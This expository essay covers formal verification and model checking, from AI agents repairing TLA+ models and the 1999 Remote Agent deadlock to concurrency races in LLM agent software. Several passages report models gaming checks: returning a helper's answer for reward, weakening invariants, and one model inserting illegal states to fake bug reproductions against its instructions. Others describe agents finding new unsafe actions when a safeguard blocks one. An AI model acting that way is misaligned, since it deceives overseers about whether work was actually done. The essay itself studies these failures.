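Language models sometimes pass a check without doing the work it was meant to test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example from training a model to write programs that meet formal specifications. One specification, for calculating the area of a farm, included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model earned the full reward by returning the helper's result. In *SpecRL* (2026), the model writes the specifications instead, and it gets no reward for conditions such as "ensures true", which every program satisfies.

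An agent repairing a TLA+ model can take similar shortcuts, such as loosening the model until it allows every recorded trace or weakening an invariant until TLC stops finding violations.

The first of these happened when Specula modelled Kudu's version of Raft. To make a trace fit, the agent let a follower replace the end of its log with whatever a message contained. This passed trace validation, but if an old message covering only the first three entries arrived late, a follower with five committed entries would delete the last two. TLC found that this violated the basic Raft invariant that servers agree on committed entries. In the correct repair, the follower deletes entries only if they conflict with the message.

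Specula needs both checks because model checking catches models that allow too much behavior, and trace validation catches models that allow too little. In the bank account example, a model in which the balance can jump to any number allows every recorded trace, but TLC will find that the final balance can be wrong. A model in which no client ever writes satisfies the invariant but can't reproduce the trace of a real deposit.

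The second kind of check catches only bugs that violate the invariant. If an agent weakened "when both clients have finished, the balance is 130" to "when both clients have finished, the balance is above 100", the lost update would pass both checks, because a final balance of 110 or 120 satisfies the weaker invariant and the recorded traces still fit the model.

To prevent this, Specula requires evidence from the project before an agent changes an invariant. Cheng and colleagues also argue that a mistaken invariant would stop the process from converging. Their argument is convincing when the invariant is too strong, because TLC keeps finding violations that are not bugs. For example, the agents assumed that two gateways in the network operating system SONiC are never both on standby, and they had to revise this invariant four times because each search found another legitimate exception. But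 an invariant that is too weak produces no violations, so the process still converges. The agents revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems, which gave them many opportunities to make one too weak.

The agents can also fake the reproduction of a bug. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, 39 false bugs reached this stage. The agent rejected 33, but for the other six it inserted illegal states into the running program to make the test fail, which its instructions prohibited. The team saw no such case with Opus 4.8, so the absence of false reports depends on the language model as well as the procedure.

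### Benchmarks of AI-written TLA+

SysMoBench, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, tests how well language models write TLA+ specifications of 11 real systems from their code. It measures whether the syntax is valid, whether TLC can run the specification, and whether the specification matches recorded traces and satisfies invariants supplied by the benchmark. In 2025, all four language models tested did well on a simple lock. On the Raft code in Etcd, a widely used data store, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the trace comparison when working directly from the code, and its specification matched 8% of the code's actions.

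By May 2026, leading language models wrote almost perfect syntax but averaged about 46% on matching traces and 41% on invariants, according to *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, a SIGOPS article by Specula's developers. They often reproduced the textbook protocol instead of the actual program. For example, when a server changes its vote in a ZooKeeper election, the new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both votes, which is a common textbook pattern but could produce a wrong count in this case.

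Specula scores 100% on SysMoBench, but the same team developed both. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of a related task, writing TLA+ from an English description. The best language model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but correct TLA+ 16% of the time.

"Correct" here meant only that TLC found no violation, and TLC also finds none in the bank model in which no client ever writes. When Bisharat and colleagues also required that something happen in the model and that its property be non-trivial, the overall success rate on the same answers fell from 10% to 1.7%.

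The earlier study *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models, most of them open. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the specifications passed TLC. None passed with the other three, but the study attributes this to errors such as conflicting directories and missing modules, so the comparison between prompts is not very informative.

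These low scores are consistent with Specula's results, because Specula's agents can read the whole program and revise their work after each failed check, and they had to repair the TLA+ models for all 48 systems. The benchmarks are good evidence that engineers should not rely on a language model's first draft, especially if the only test is whether TLC accepts it.

### Invariants that no document states

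Specula's agents could cite several sources for each invariant. They cited code and comments for 87% of their invariants, issue trackers and similar records for 74%, and documentation for only 20%. An invariant inferred from code may repeat the programmers' mistakes, just as IBM's equivalence checks treated any error in an old circuit as correct. Issues and past repairs depend less on the code, but they mostly record failures that somebody has already noticed.

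Specula identified MongoDB's weaker guarantee as deliberate because the revision history contained an explanation. If a programmer had made the same change by accident and left no explanation, the code would look the same, and an agent might accept the weaker guarantee as intended. Trace validation would not expose the mistake, because the model would match the program.

Fewer than 1% of Specula's invariants are liveness properties. It relies mostly on TLC's deadlock check, which can detect that a whole program has stopped but not that a single client is waiting forever while the others carry on. Specula could therefore easily miss a bug like the one Amazon's engineers missed in their lock manager.

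Trace validation can also check a model only against what the program did while the agents were recording it. SIGOPS describes a test of another lock where the traces never included one of the ways to acquire it, so they could not confirm that part of the model. Traces are especially likely to miss code that handles rare failures.

It is hard to know what to conclude when Specula finds no bugs. With Sonnet 4.6, it reported none in MongoDB or in sofa-jraft, a Raft library, although in other runs it has found 15 in MongoDB and 10 in sofa-jraft. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula does not formally guarantee that it has modelled everything or inferred every property a system should have.

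## Concurrency errors in AI agents, from a 1999 spacecraft to language models

Specula's agents look for concurrency errors in other people's programs, but the software that runs an agent can also contain them. In a May 1999 test, NASA put an AI system called Remote Agent in control of its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Less than a day into the test, two of the program's threads stopped because each was waiting for the other. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker to find the same kind of error in another part of the program.

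### The 1997 check

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Remote Agent so that operators could give a spacecraft goals instead of a timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a plan, a diagnosis program worked out which components had failed, and an executive carried out the plan by running many tasks at once. Remote Agent reasoned from human-written descriptions of the spacecraft and contained no language model.

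Tasks can interfere with each other, for example when one needs the camera on and another tries to turn it off. A task therefore had to lock a condition such as "the camera is on" in a table before making it true. The executive also kept a database of the spacecraft's current state. If a locked condition stopped being true, a background process called the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on that condition. The daemon slept until the table or the database changed.

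*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked this part of the executive with SPIN in April and May 1997. SPIN is a model checker with its own input language, PROMELA. Unlike TLC, it follows one run as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another branch, so its first counterexample may be much longer than necessary. SPIN also saves work through partial-order reduction. If one process changes only x and another changes only y, running them in either order leads to the same state, so SPIN can often explore just one order.

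The team reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines of PROMELA, with only a few tasks and conditions. This took about 12 person-weeks, and checking took another week. Versions of the model typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each in 20 seconds or less. The team simplified the program by judgement and did not prove that the simplifications preserved its errors, so it may have missed some. Every error the team found in the model was also in the program.

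It checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition stops being true, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

SPIN's counterexamples revealed five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. In the first error, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against interruption, but not the release itself.

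Another error was in the daemon. Each kind of event had a counter so that the daemon could detect changes that happened while it was busy.

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no problem.
2. It looks at the counters, sees no new events, and decides to go to sleep.
3. Before it does, a locked condition stops being true. The signal raises a counter that the daemon has already looked at.
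4. The daemon goes to sleep, and the tasks carry on as if the condition still held.

Havelund and colleagues proposed putting steps 2 and 4 in a critical section, so that no other process could run between them. Remote Agent's programmers said the errors would probably not have been found without model checking.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that at around seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team used low-level commands to get more information from the executive, ended the run, and identified the cause by late afternoon.

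Two threads in the executive activated each other through events. Havelund and colleagues print an anonymised version of the first thread's code, which amounts to this:

```
repeat forever:
    if my_count = event1.count then wait for event1
    my_count := event1.count
    ...
    signal event2
```

The second thread signalled event 1 and waited for event 2. They could deadlock as follows:

1. The first thread compares the two counts, sees no new event, and decides to wait.
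2. Before it starts waiting, the second thread signals event 1. This raises the counter and wakes every thread that is waiting for the event, but there are none yet.
3. The second thread waits for event 2.
4. The first thread starts waiting for event 1, which has already happened. It will signal event 2 only after it wakes up.

The daemon had the same kind of error, but the next change to the table or the database would have woken it. Here, each thread depended on the other to wake it. Amazon's DNS outage also began with a check whose result was out of date.

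According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. By the 3/N rule, that supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 runs. The failure in flight may have been very bad luck, but more likely the threads' timing was different on the spacecraft. Timing depends on what else the computer is doing. One known difference from the rehearsals was that the planner had a different file of asteroid targets and took a different path to its plan, though Nayak and colleagues do not link this to the deadlock.

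The team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They also thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur, based on the same ground tests that had failed to reveal it. The team prepared a procedure in case it did recur. On Friday 21 May, a six-hour run achieved the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives without another deadlock.

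### A weekend with the source code

That Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the model-checking researchers the executive's source code without telling them where the error was. The researchers knew only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon it passed these to a second group, without saying what it suspected. The second group wrote a small model in Java and used Java PathFinder, a tool the researchers had built after 1997, to translate it into PROMELA. On Sunday morning SPIN reported the deadlock that had stopped the real program.

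Much of this speed came from the researchers' experience. Members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search to a few lines that took about two hours to model. SPIN then confirmed their suspicion, which was much easier than searching the whole executive. The weekend's work is good evidence that model checking could have exposed the error before the flight, but only if someone had applied it to the right code.

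The event counters could grow without limit, so the Java model counted 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Three signals in quick succession would therefore look like none. The researchers later built a tool that removes the counters and records only whether two of them are equal. When a signal raises one of two equal counters, they become unequal. If they already differ, the tool may let the checker try both equal and unequal. This can produce false alarms but cannot cause the checker to miss an error.

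Charles Pecheur, one of the researchers, asked in his slides whether verification could have found the bug, and answered that it had, "two years ago!" The first check had found the same type of error, but not this one, because the faulty code did not yet exist. The 1997 work was also a trial of the method, so the researchers had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. Even so, they had described the pattern and its remedy, and reading new code for it would have taken very little effort.

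Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language to make deadlocks impossible, gave another explanation in an interview with the podcast CoRecursive. He recalled a formal proof that the language did prevent them, but the proof held only if programmers used just the language's own constructs. One programmer could not get the behaviour he needed that way, so he called a lower-level LISP function. Garret blames himself for not making the rule clear. He may remember the proof as stronger than it was, since Havelund and colleagues describe finding errors in the executive's core services, not proving that there were none.

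### The language model as an unpredictable component

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. A program sends the language model some text, and the reply may name a tool to use, such as a web search or a payment. The program checks whether the agent has permission, runs the tool, saves the result in memory, and sends the language model the next text. Everything in this loop except the language model is ordinary software, so a model checker can search a specification of that software, as it can for DynamoDB or ZooKeeper.

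The language model has billions of parameters and no specification. A checker can still treat it as a component that may return any reply at any time, much like the stand-in for most of the processors in McMillan's coherence proof. The number of possible replies is unlimited, but the program around the model responds to only a few features of each one, such as the tool it names and the amount to pay. The engineer lists the kinds of reply that the program handles differently, including malformed ones, and the checker tries each kind at every point where a reply could arrive.

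If the checker finds no violation, the result holds for any language model connected to the program, even one that makes mistakes, follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, or tries to evade the rules. The engineer doesn't need to know how likely these behaviors are. But the checker will also report sequences of replies that a competent language model would never give, and it can't confirm any property that depends on the replies being good.

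### Approval withdrawn before payment

Suppose an agent may pay a bill only while the customer's approval stands, and the customer can withdraw approval at any time. The payment tool first checks for approval and then pays. A small TLA+ specification could describe the steps like this:

```
Reply == /\ stage = "idle"
         /\ \E r \in {"pay", "other"} :
              stage' = IF r = "pay" THEN "requested" ELSE "idle"
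         /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, bad>>

Check == /\ stage = "requested"
         /\ stage' = IF approved THEN "cleared" ELSE "idle"
         /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, bad>>

Pay ==   /\ stage = "cleared"
         /\ stage' = "idle"
         /\ bad' = (bad \/ ~approved)
         /\ UNCHANGED approved

Customer == /\ approved' \in {TRUE, FALSE}
            /\ UNCHANGED <<stage, bad>>
```

The sign `\E` means "for some", `\/` means "or", and `~` means "not". `Reply` represents the language model, which can request a payment whenever the program is idle, with or without a good reason. `Customer` can give or withdraw approval at any moment. The variable `bad` becomes true if a payment goes out without approval, and the invariant is that `bad` stays false.

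The program can be in only six states before something goes wrong, and TLC would find a shortest counterexample of five steps:

| Step | Stage | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | no |
| 1. The language model requests a payment | requested | no |
| 2. The customer approves | requested | yes |
| 3. The check succeeds | cleared | yes |
| 4. The customer withdraws approval | cleared | no |
| 5. The tool pays | idle | no |

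A tester could easily miss this error. Suppose customers withdraw one approval in 1,000, at a random moment within ten minutes of giving it, and the tool pays a fifth of a second after checking for approval. About one payment in three million would then go wrong. By the 3/N rule, a tester would need nine million payments for a 95% chance of seeing the error, but it would occur about once every three days in a service that makes a million payments a day. If the program checks for approval and then lets the language model work for 30 seconds before it pays, the rate rises to one in 20,000, or 50 cases a day.

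The fix is to make the check and the payment a single step. In the specification, this means merging two formulas, which leaves four reachable states, none of them bad. The real program takes more work, because it has to lock the approval while it pays. A withdrawal of approval that arrives during the payment then has to wait, and the customer learns that it came too late. If the approval is in one company's database and the payment goes through another's, someone must also decide when a withdrawal takes effect.

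The repaired version still has a flaw that the invariant doesn't cover. Approval remains in place after a payment, so the language model can request the same payment again and the tool will pay twice. TLC reports no error because each payment has approval. To prevent this, a payment must use up the approval. The specification also leaves out the amount and the recipient. If the real program stores only a yes or no, a customer could approve a payment of 50 to the electricity company and the language model could request 5,000 to someone else. The approval must therefore specify the exact payment. A checker would catch both problems only after someone thought to put them in the specification.

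With all these repairs, a search can show that the specified program makes no unapproved payment, but not that an approved payment is wise. The customer may approve a forged invoice because the language model described it as genuine, and every step would still follow the specification. Adding the property "the agent recommends only sensible payments" would not help, because the checker lets the language model return anything and would immediately find a run with a foolish recommendation. Failures in a language model's own outputs require other methods.

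### Agents that share a memory

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, applies model checking to systems in which several agents work at the same time and exchange information through a shared memory. In Khan's TLA+ model, an agent reads some shared values and the list of available tools, generates a response, and then writes its results in one step. The model does not restrict the values an agent writes, so it covers whatever the language models might produce.

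Agents differ from most database programs in their long middle phase. A database transaction usually lasts a fraction of a second, but a language model may take seconds or minutes to respond, and other agents keep working in the meantime. Khan constructs an example in which an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Another agent then changes the date to 21 June. The first agent still books the flight for the 14th, although no component has failed.

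Khan's name for this is stale generation. Suppose agent i reads a value at time rᵢ and writes its results at time wᵢ, while agent j writes a new value in the same place at time wⱼ. Stale generation occurs if

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and the new value differs from the one that agent i read. The lost deposit in the bank account also fits this definition. Khan defines three more anomalies in the same model and uses TLC to find an example of each:

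| Anomaly | What happens | Smallest example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since it was read | 5 states |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call | 4 states |
| Causal cascade | The system undoes one operation but keeps another that relied on it | 2 operations |
| Tool-effect reordering | The program carries out an agent's actions in a different order from the one the agent gave | 3 states |

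In a fifth anomaly, split view, two agents read different copies of the same data. Khan handles it separately because the main model has only one copy of the memory. None of the examples in the table needed more than two agents, two memory locations, or four operations.

Stale generation can occur even if everything an agent reads is correct when it reads it. TLC found an example after 1,934 states, in which the flight agent read a correct date and the error came later. To prevent this, the system must either keep the values from changing until the agent has finished or check them again before the agent writes.

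Khan also modelled CodeCRDT, a system in which several agents write code in parallel, and TLC found that it allows stale generation. The largest complete search, for a different property of the same system, covered 9.3 million states in 38 seconds, but included only two agents, one memory location and three operations. Searches of larger configurations found no violation but did not finish.

### How common the anomalies are

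Two of the errors occur in software that people use. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the component that runs tools could carry out actions in the wrong order. Such an error can be worse than a similar one in a database, because a program can undo a change to its own records but cannot recall an email or, often, a payment.

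In 300 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the task. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce such extremes. Khan had no records of stale generation causing harm in a deployed system, and a survey of existing software suggested that only certain designs are prone to it.

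The formal definition also counts some harmless cases, much as the bank model with one flag per client raised a false alarm over a deposit of zero. Khan repeated some of the agents' work with the up-to-date value to see whether their decisions changed. They always changed for an agent whose job was to assess the value, and never for an agent whose work didn't depend on it.

Khan compared two ways to prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent reserves what it needs before reading and holds it until it has written its results, so other agents have to wait. With validation, agents work without waiting, and the system checks before each write whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it discards the work and the agent starts again. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation used about 8% more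 tokens (the units of text that language models process) on one task and made no clear difference on the others. A version that skipped the check for agents that wrote nothing still allowed stale generation in 3% of sessions on one task.

To prevent causal cascades, Khan wrote a program that tracks which operations depend on which, and tested it on recorded sessions from three families of language models. In 120 of these sessions, a supervising agent had withdrawn a plan that other agents were using. Without protection, work based on the withdrawn plan survived, but the program prevented this every time. By the 3/N rule, 120 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. Khan also used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to show that the program can't reach a state with a causal cascade. The proof covers the program as written, but depends on a few stated assumptions,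 such as the correctness of the standard library.

### Ways around a safeguard

Most work on making agents safe checks the agent's actions rather than the software around it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour, and finds that model checking is the most common algorithm. Many of these studies treat a plan as a finite list of actions and test it against a rule such as "log in before reading customer data". This takes less computation than searching every possible reply, but it covers only that plan. If the plan leaves out what other agents and customers might do in the meantime, the check will miss a withdrawn approval.

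Blocking unsafe actions one at a time can also work poorly. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another. Remote Agent's programmer had similarly bypassed the language meant to prevent deadlocks. If an agent that needs approval to use the payment tool can also open a web browser with a saved credit card, the specification has to include the browser. Otherwise the invariant can hold for the payment tool while the agent pays through the browser without approval.

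Dantas and colleagues consider the specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English task descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. The task is hard even for people. Someone translating "Never pay without approval" has to decide whether an approval can be used twice, whether it covers a particular amount, and when its withdrawal takes effect, because the wording leaves these points open. A checker will accept whatever the translator chose.

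The evidence is still limited. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains. They expect further research to change the figures substantially.

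## What the cases share and where they differ

Nine of the projects described so far left enough on record to compare:

| System | Method | Other testing | Example of a bug found | Effort | Missed or not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 arithmetic | Symbolic simulation, theorem proving | 2.4 × 10¹¹ simulated cycles for the whole chip project | Wrong rounding for one random operand pair in 5 × 10²⁰ | Over 10,000 proofs across the chip | No design error known by 2003 in the verified parts |
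| Core i7 execution cluster | Symbolic simulation | Basic and stress tests, whole-chip simulation | Various | About 20 person-years | Three bugs in the first chips |
| AMD K7 arithmetic | Theorem proving | About 80 million test vectors | Two design flaws | About 3,000 lemmas | Errors inside the adders and multipliers |
| SCI | Model checking | Simulation with the same checks | A write during a flush leaves a line in an unforeseen state | 3,700 lines of model and properties | More than three processors |
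| S3.mp | Model checking | Intensive simulation | A reader drops off the list of copies | Two checkers, one purpose-built | The three-node search missed this four-node bug |
| Alpha 21264 | Proof by hand | Two years of design work before the proof | One wrong table entry | Over two person-years | Parts that the unfinished proof never reached |
| DynamoDB | Model checking | Fault injection, stress tests, informal proofs | Data loss after 35 steps | A couple of weeks for the first specification | The 2025 race, in software with no model |
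| ShardStore | Property-based testing, stateless model checking | Unit tests, code review | Data lost when an identifier matched a marker | 21 person-months | A bug hidden by an oversized test cache |
| Remote Agent | Model checking | About 3,000 runs on Earth before the flight | A signal lost just before a process sleeps | 12 person-weeks of modelling | The same kind of error in later code |

The effort column doesn't show how much work it takes to find a bug, because the designs were at different stages and had different numbers of errors left. The last column is more informative. No tool in these projects passed a case that violated the property the engineers had written. The projects missed bugs because properties were too weak, models or tests were too narrow, or nobody had modelled the code.

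### Conditions for success

In every project, someone could write down exactly what counted as wrong. The arithmetic standard defines the correct product of two numbers, and a storage service must not lose a write that it has confirmed. The checks do not catch violations of other properties, such as the data leaks that Bar Kama and Kaivola found in Intel circuits that had long been verified.

Some failures are hard to express as a property. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, count metastable failures, in which an overload outlasts its cause, among the most important reasons cloud systems become unavailable. They add that retrying a fixed number of times after a timeout, which people still widely recommend, can cause such a failure.

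The systems were also discrete. A message has arrived or it hasn't, and a register holds one of a finite number of values, so a checker can work out every possible next state. The voltages in a physical chip vary continuously, and Kaivola and colleagues point out that engineers can't always model a chip's electrical behaviour accurately in advance. But digital circuits keep their voltages close enough to the levels that represent 0 and 1 that the discrete description almost always holds. Intel tests manufactured chips partly to find cases where it doesn't.

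For the distributed systems, engineers could list the faults that might occur. The list can be short because many causes have the same effect. Whether a server loses power, crashes or has its cable pulled out, the other servers stop getting answers from it. A checker tries every combination of the listed faults within the limits of the model, but it never tries a fault that isn't listed.

Most of the concurrency errors appeared in small models. SCI's errors needed two processors, and S3.mp's worst one needed four nodes. This makes sense, because a protocol error usually involves only the few machines handling the same data at the same time. But these results don't show that small models are sufficient, because a search limited to four machines can find only the errors that four machines can produce. A fair test has to start from failures found some other way.

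### Operands, orderings and omissions

An error that depends on the operands happens every time someone uses those operands, which is how Nicely could trace his wrong total to a single division. Engineers also know the full range of inputs in advance, and once they understand the error, they can calculate how likely random inputs are to trigger it. Shrinking the design doesn't help much in finding such errors. The Pentium 4's multiplication error, for example, involved a 1 in bit 54 of the product, which an 8-bit version of the multiplier wouldn't have.

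An error that depends on the order of events may not recur even with identical inputs. Its probability depends on how busy the machine is and what else it is running, so engineers can't calculate it from the design, and a rate measured in the laboratory may be wrong in use. A model checker avoids this problem by trying every order, however unlikely. Engineers can usually shrink these designs drastically for checking, because a protocol tends to treat all data alike.

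Leaving out a component is different because no amount of extra searching can make up for it. However long TLC searched the model of DynamoDB's replication, it could not have checked the DNS software that failed in 2025, because the model did not include it. Lamport describes a similar problem at Intel, where engineers checked a new unit's design before anyone wrote the detailed circuit description. The unit had the lowest number of bugs per line, and no errors in its coherence protocol turned up later. However, one bug in the areas they had checked reached a manufactured chip. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

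Such a claim is more dangerous than forgetting a component, because it gives reviewers a reason not to look. The best defence is to turn the claim into a check that runs whenever the whole system runs, as Intel did with its assumptions about the rest of the Core i7. Tests of the complete system are also valuable because they include every component, even those that nobody thought to model.

### Failures that users reported

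In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) began with failures in systems that people were using. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the issue trackers of five systems that store or process data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Two people analysed each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

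The results support the use of small models. Two machines were enough to produce 84% of the failures, and three were enough for 98%. One failure needed more than 1,024, because it occurred only when the number of connections exceeded an operating-system limit. Yuan and colleagues conclude that people using model checkers need to check no more than three machines. Three is a good place to start, but that limit is slightly too low, since S3.mp's error needed four.

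None of the 198 failures depended on the contents of users' data, but about three-quarters needed at least two events, such as a client writing to a file and another server starting up. In 88% of those, the events had to occur in a particular order. These events are much coarser than the steps in a TLA+ trace, however, so a failure that needs three events could easily need dozens of steps in a model.

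The most serious failures had simpler causes. Forty-eight of the 198 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or their access to the system. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that it could have survived, then handled it wrongly:

- In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the code for handling the error was obviously inadequate. It was empty, shut everything down for too broad a range of errors, or contained a note to finish it later.
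- In another 23%, the code was specific to the system, but any test that ran all of it would have exposed the mistake.
- In the remaining 34%, the mistake was complex, and developers had not anticipated the situation.

An empty error handler in CloudStack contained the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." An unfinished handler in MapReduce contained little more than "TODO" and a line that wrote to the log. When the rare error occurred, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop the programs left running.

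A model of the design would probably miss most of these mistakes, because it would describe how the system should recover from an error and leave out the unfinished code. Yuan and colleagues' Aspirator, a much simpler tool, can find many of them by scanning code for the three obvious patterns. It took less than 15 seconds per system and found 121 new bugs in nine systems, along with 379 questionable handlers and 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 bugs and questionable handlers that the team reported. Aspirator would also have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four sampled systems written in Java. For a team that has never run its error-handling code, doing so is a better first step than learning TLA+.

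DynamoDB differed because Rath had already tested it extensively with simulated faults. The sample also favours failures that users noticed and developers explained. If one ordering in a billion silently loses a write, the user may never notice, and developers may never find the cause. The study therefore probably underrepresents the kind of error Amazon used TLC to find. The percentages for catastrophic failures are also imprecise because the sample included only 48 of them. The combined figure of 58% for the easily detectable mistakes has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 21 of the 48 failures came from HBase.

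One of the complex failures would have been hard for a model checker to catch too. A client with faulty memory read good data from HDFS, found that the checksums didn't match, and reported the data as corrupt. It did this for almost every block it read. HDFS accepted the reports without checking its own copies and marked the blocks as unrecoverable for everyone. A model could have exposed this only if an engineer had included faulty client memory in it.

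### Bugs in formally verified systems

Amazon's TLA+ models covered designs, and nobody proved that the code matched them. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that went further, with machine-checked proofs about the code itself. The systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The team read the code and tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

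| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between the verified code and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's proofs still passed after the team disabled its protection against repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

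The bug in Chapar's handling of repeated messages arose because the proof assumed a reliable network, but the code sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages.

1. Client A sets a value to "NA", then changes it to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" elsewhere.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update, and a server applies it again.
4. Client C reads "Reply", but finds "NA" where the request should be.

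Chapar was supposed to guarantee that anyone who saw a reply could also see the request it answered. The algorithm was correct for a reliable network, but the engineers had connected it to an unreliable one. In the terms used for Amazon's models, the list of faults left out an unreliable network.

Another bug crashed code generated from a verified program. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory for its nested calls. The proof showed that the function returned the right list, but not that the computer had enough memory for the function to finish.

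The build tool failed in a more basic way: it stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It would then accept any program, even one that asserted "false". None of the projects in the first table reported a failure like this. Engineers can easily guard against it by running the tools on a program that should fail verification.

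The specification bug in IronFleet is more debatable. Its developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include protection against repeated requests, and that applications could provide it themselves. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because many applications would expect the guarantee. Both sides used the term "linearizability", so a careful engineer could have relied on a protection that the proof didn't cover.

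The team searched specifically for mistakes in the three systems' distributed protocols and, after more than eight months, had found none. This is good evidence that the proofs worked. A mistake can survive in verified code only if the specification or the tools also have a flaw that hides it. This happened to the Core i7 team when the circuit and its specification were both missing the same update.

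For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues collected a year of bug reports from four unverified production systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 (about 2%) were in the protocols, whereas 390 were in storage or management tools. They warn against comparing these totals with those of the prototypes, which have far fewer features and users. But verifying only a protocol would leave out the parts of these systems where most of the reported bugs were. A single protocol error might still do more damage than many errors in a management tool.

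Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes a similar argument about programs based on the Raft protocol, which has a TLA+ specification. The company sells software testing, so it has an interest in emphasising what specifications leave out, but it still considers a formal specification a great starting point. It argues that programmers' mistaken assumptions can still undermine the code, and the evidence from the three verified prototypes supports this.

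### Who publishes, and what they leave out

Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, searched Google Scholar for papers from 2013 to 2023 and found 290. Removing duplicates and papers that didn't describe industrial use left 37. They kept the 16 that best explained the reasons for using TLA+, the model's assumptions, its connection to the code and the drawbacks.

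Ten of the 16 papers were about cloud computing, and 13 described using TLA+ early in the design. All 16 reported benefits, mainly finding subtle bugs, improving the design and understanding the system better. The main obstacles were learning the language and deciding how much detail to include. Too much detail makes a model require more resources and causes state explosion, while too little leaves few errors to find. Only three papers described an automatic link between the model and the code, so many others shared Amazon's difficulty in keeping the two consistent.

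The language is one obstacle, and another is a lack of training in systematic testing generally, which friendlier notation would not fix. According to Brooker and Desai, many experienced engineers who join AWS are unfamiliar with deterministic simulation, even though it runs ordinary code.

We can infer very little about how often TLA+ succeeds from the fact that all 16 reports are favourable. People who give up on a method seldom write a paper about it, and companies may keep both successes and failures confidential. Suppose 100 teams try TLA+ and 20 find it useful. If half of the successful teams publish but only one of the other 80 does, ten of the 11 published reports will be favourable, even though 80 of the 100 attempts failed. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the published record rules them out. Bögli and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favours success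 stories.

The reports aren't independent of one another either. Seven of the 16 cite the paper by Newcombe and colleagues, and engineers at Huawei named it as a key reason for trying TLA+. Even AWS has published results for only a small fraction of its more than 100 TLA+ models. The growth in publications is weak evidence of growing industrial use, because Bögli and colleagues measured it on all 261 distinct papers before rejecting most of them.

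Selection bias is a serious problem for claims about the typical costs and benefits of these methods, but it matters much less for the claim that they can find bugs that tests have missed. If a trace leads to a real failure and the developers confirm it, the bug exists no matter how many other teams found nothing.

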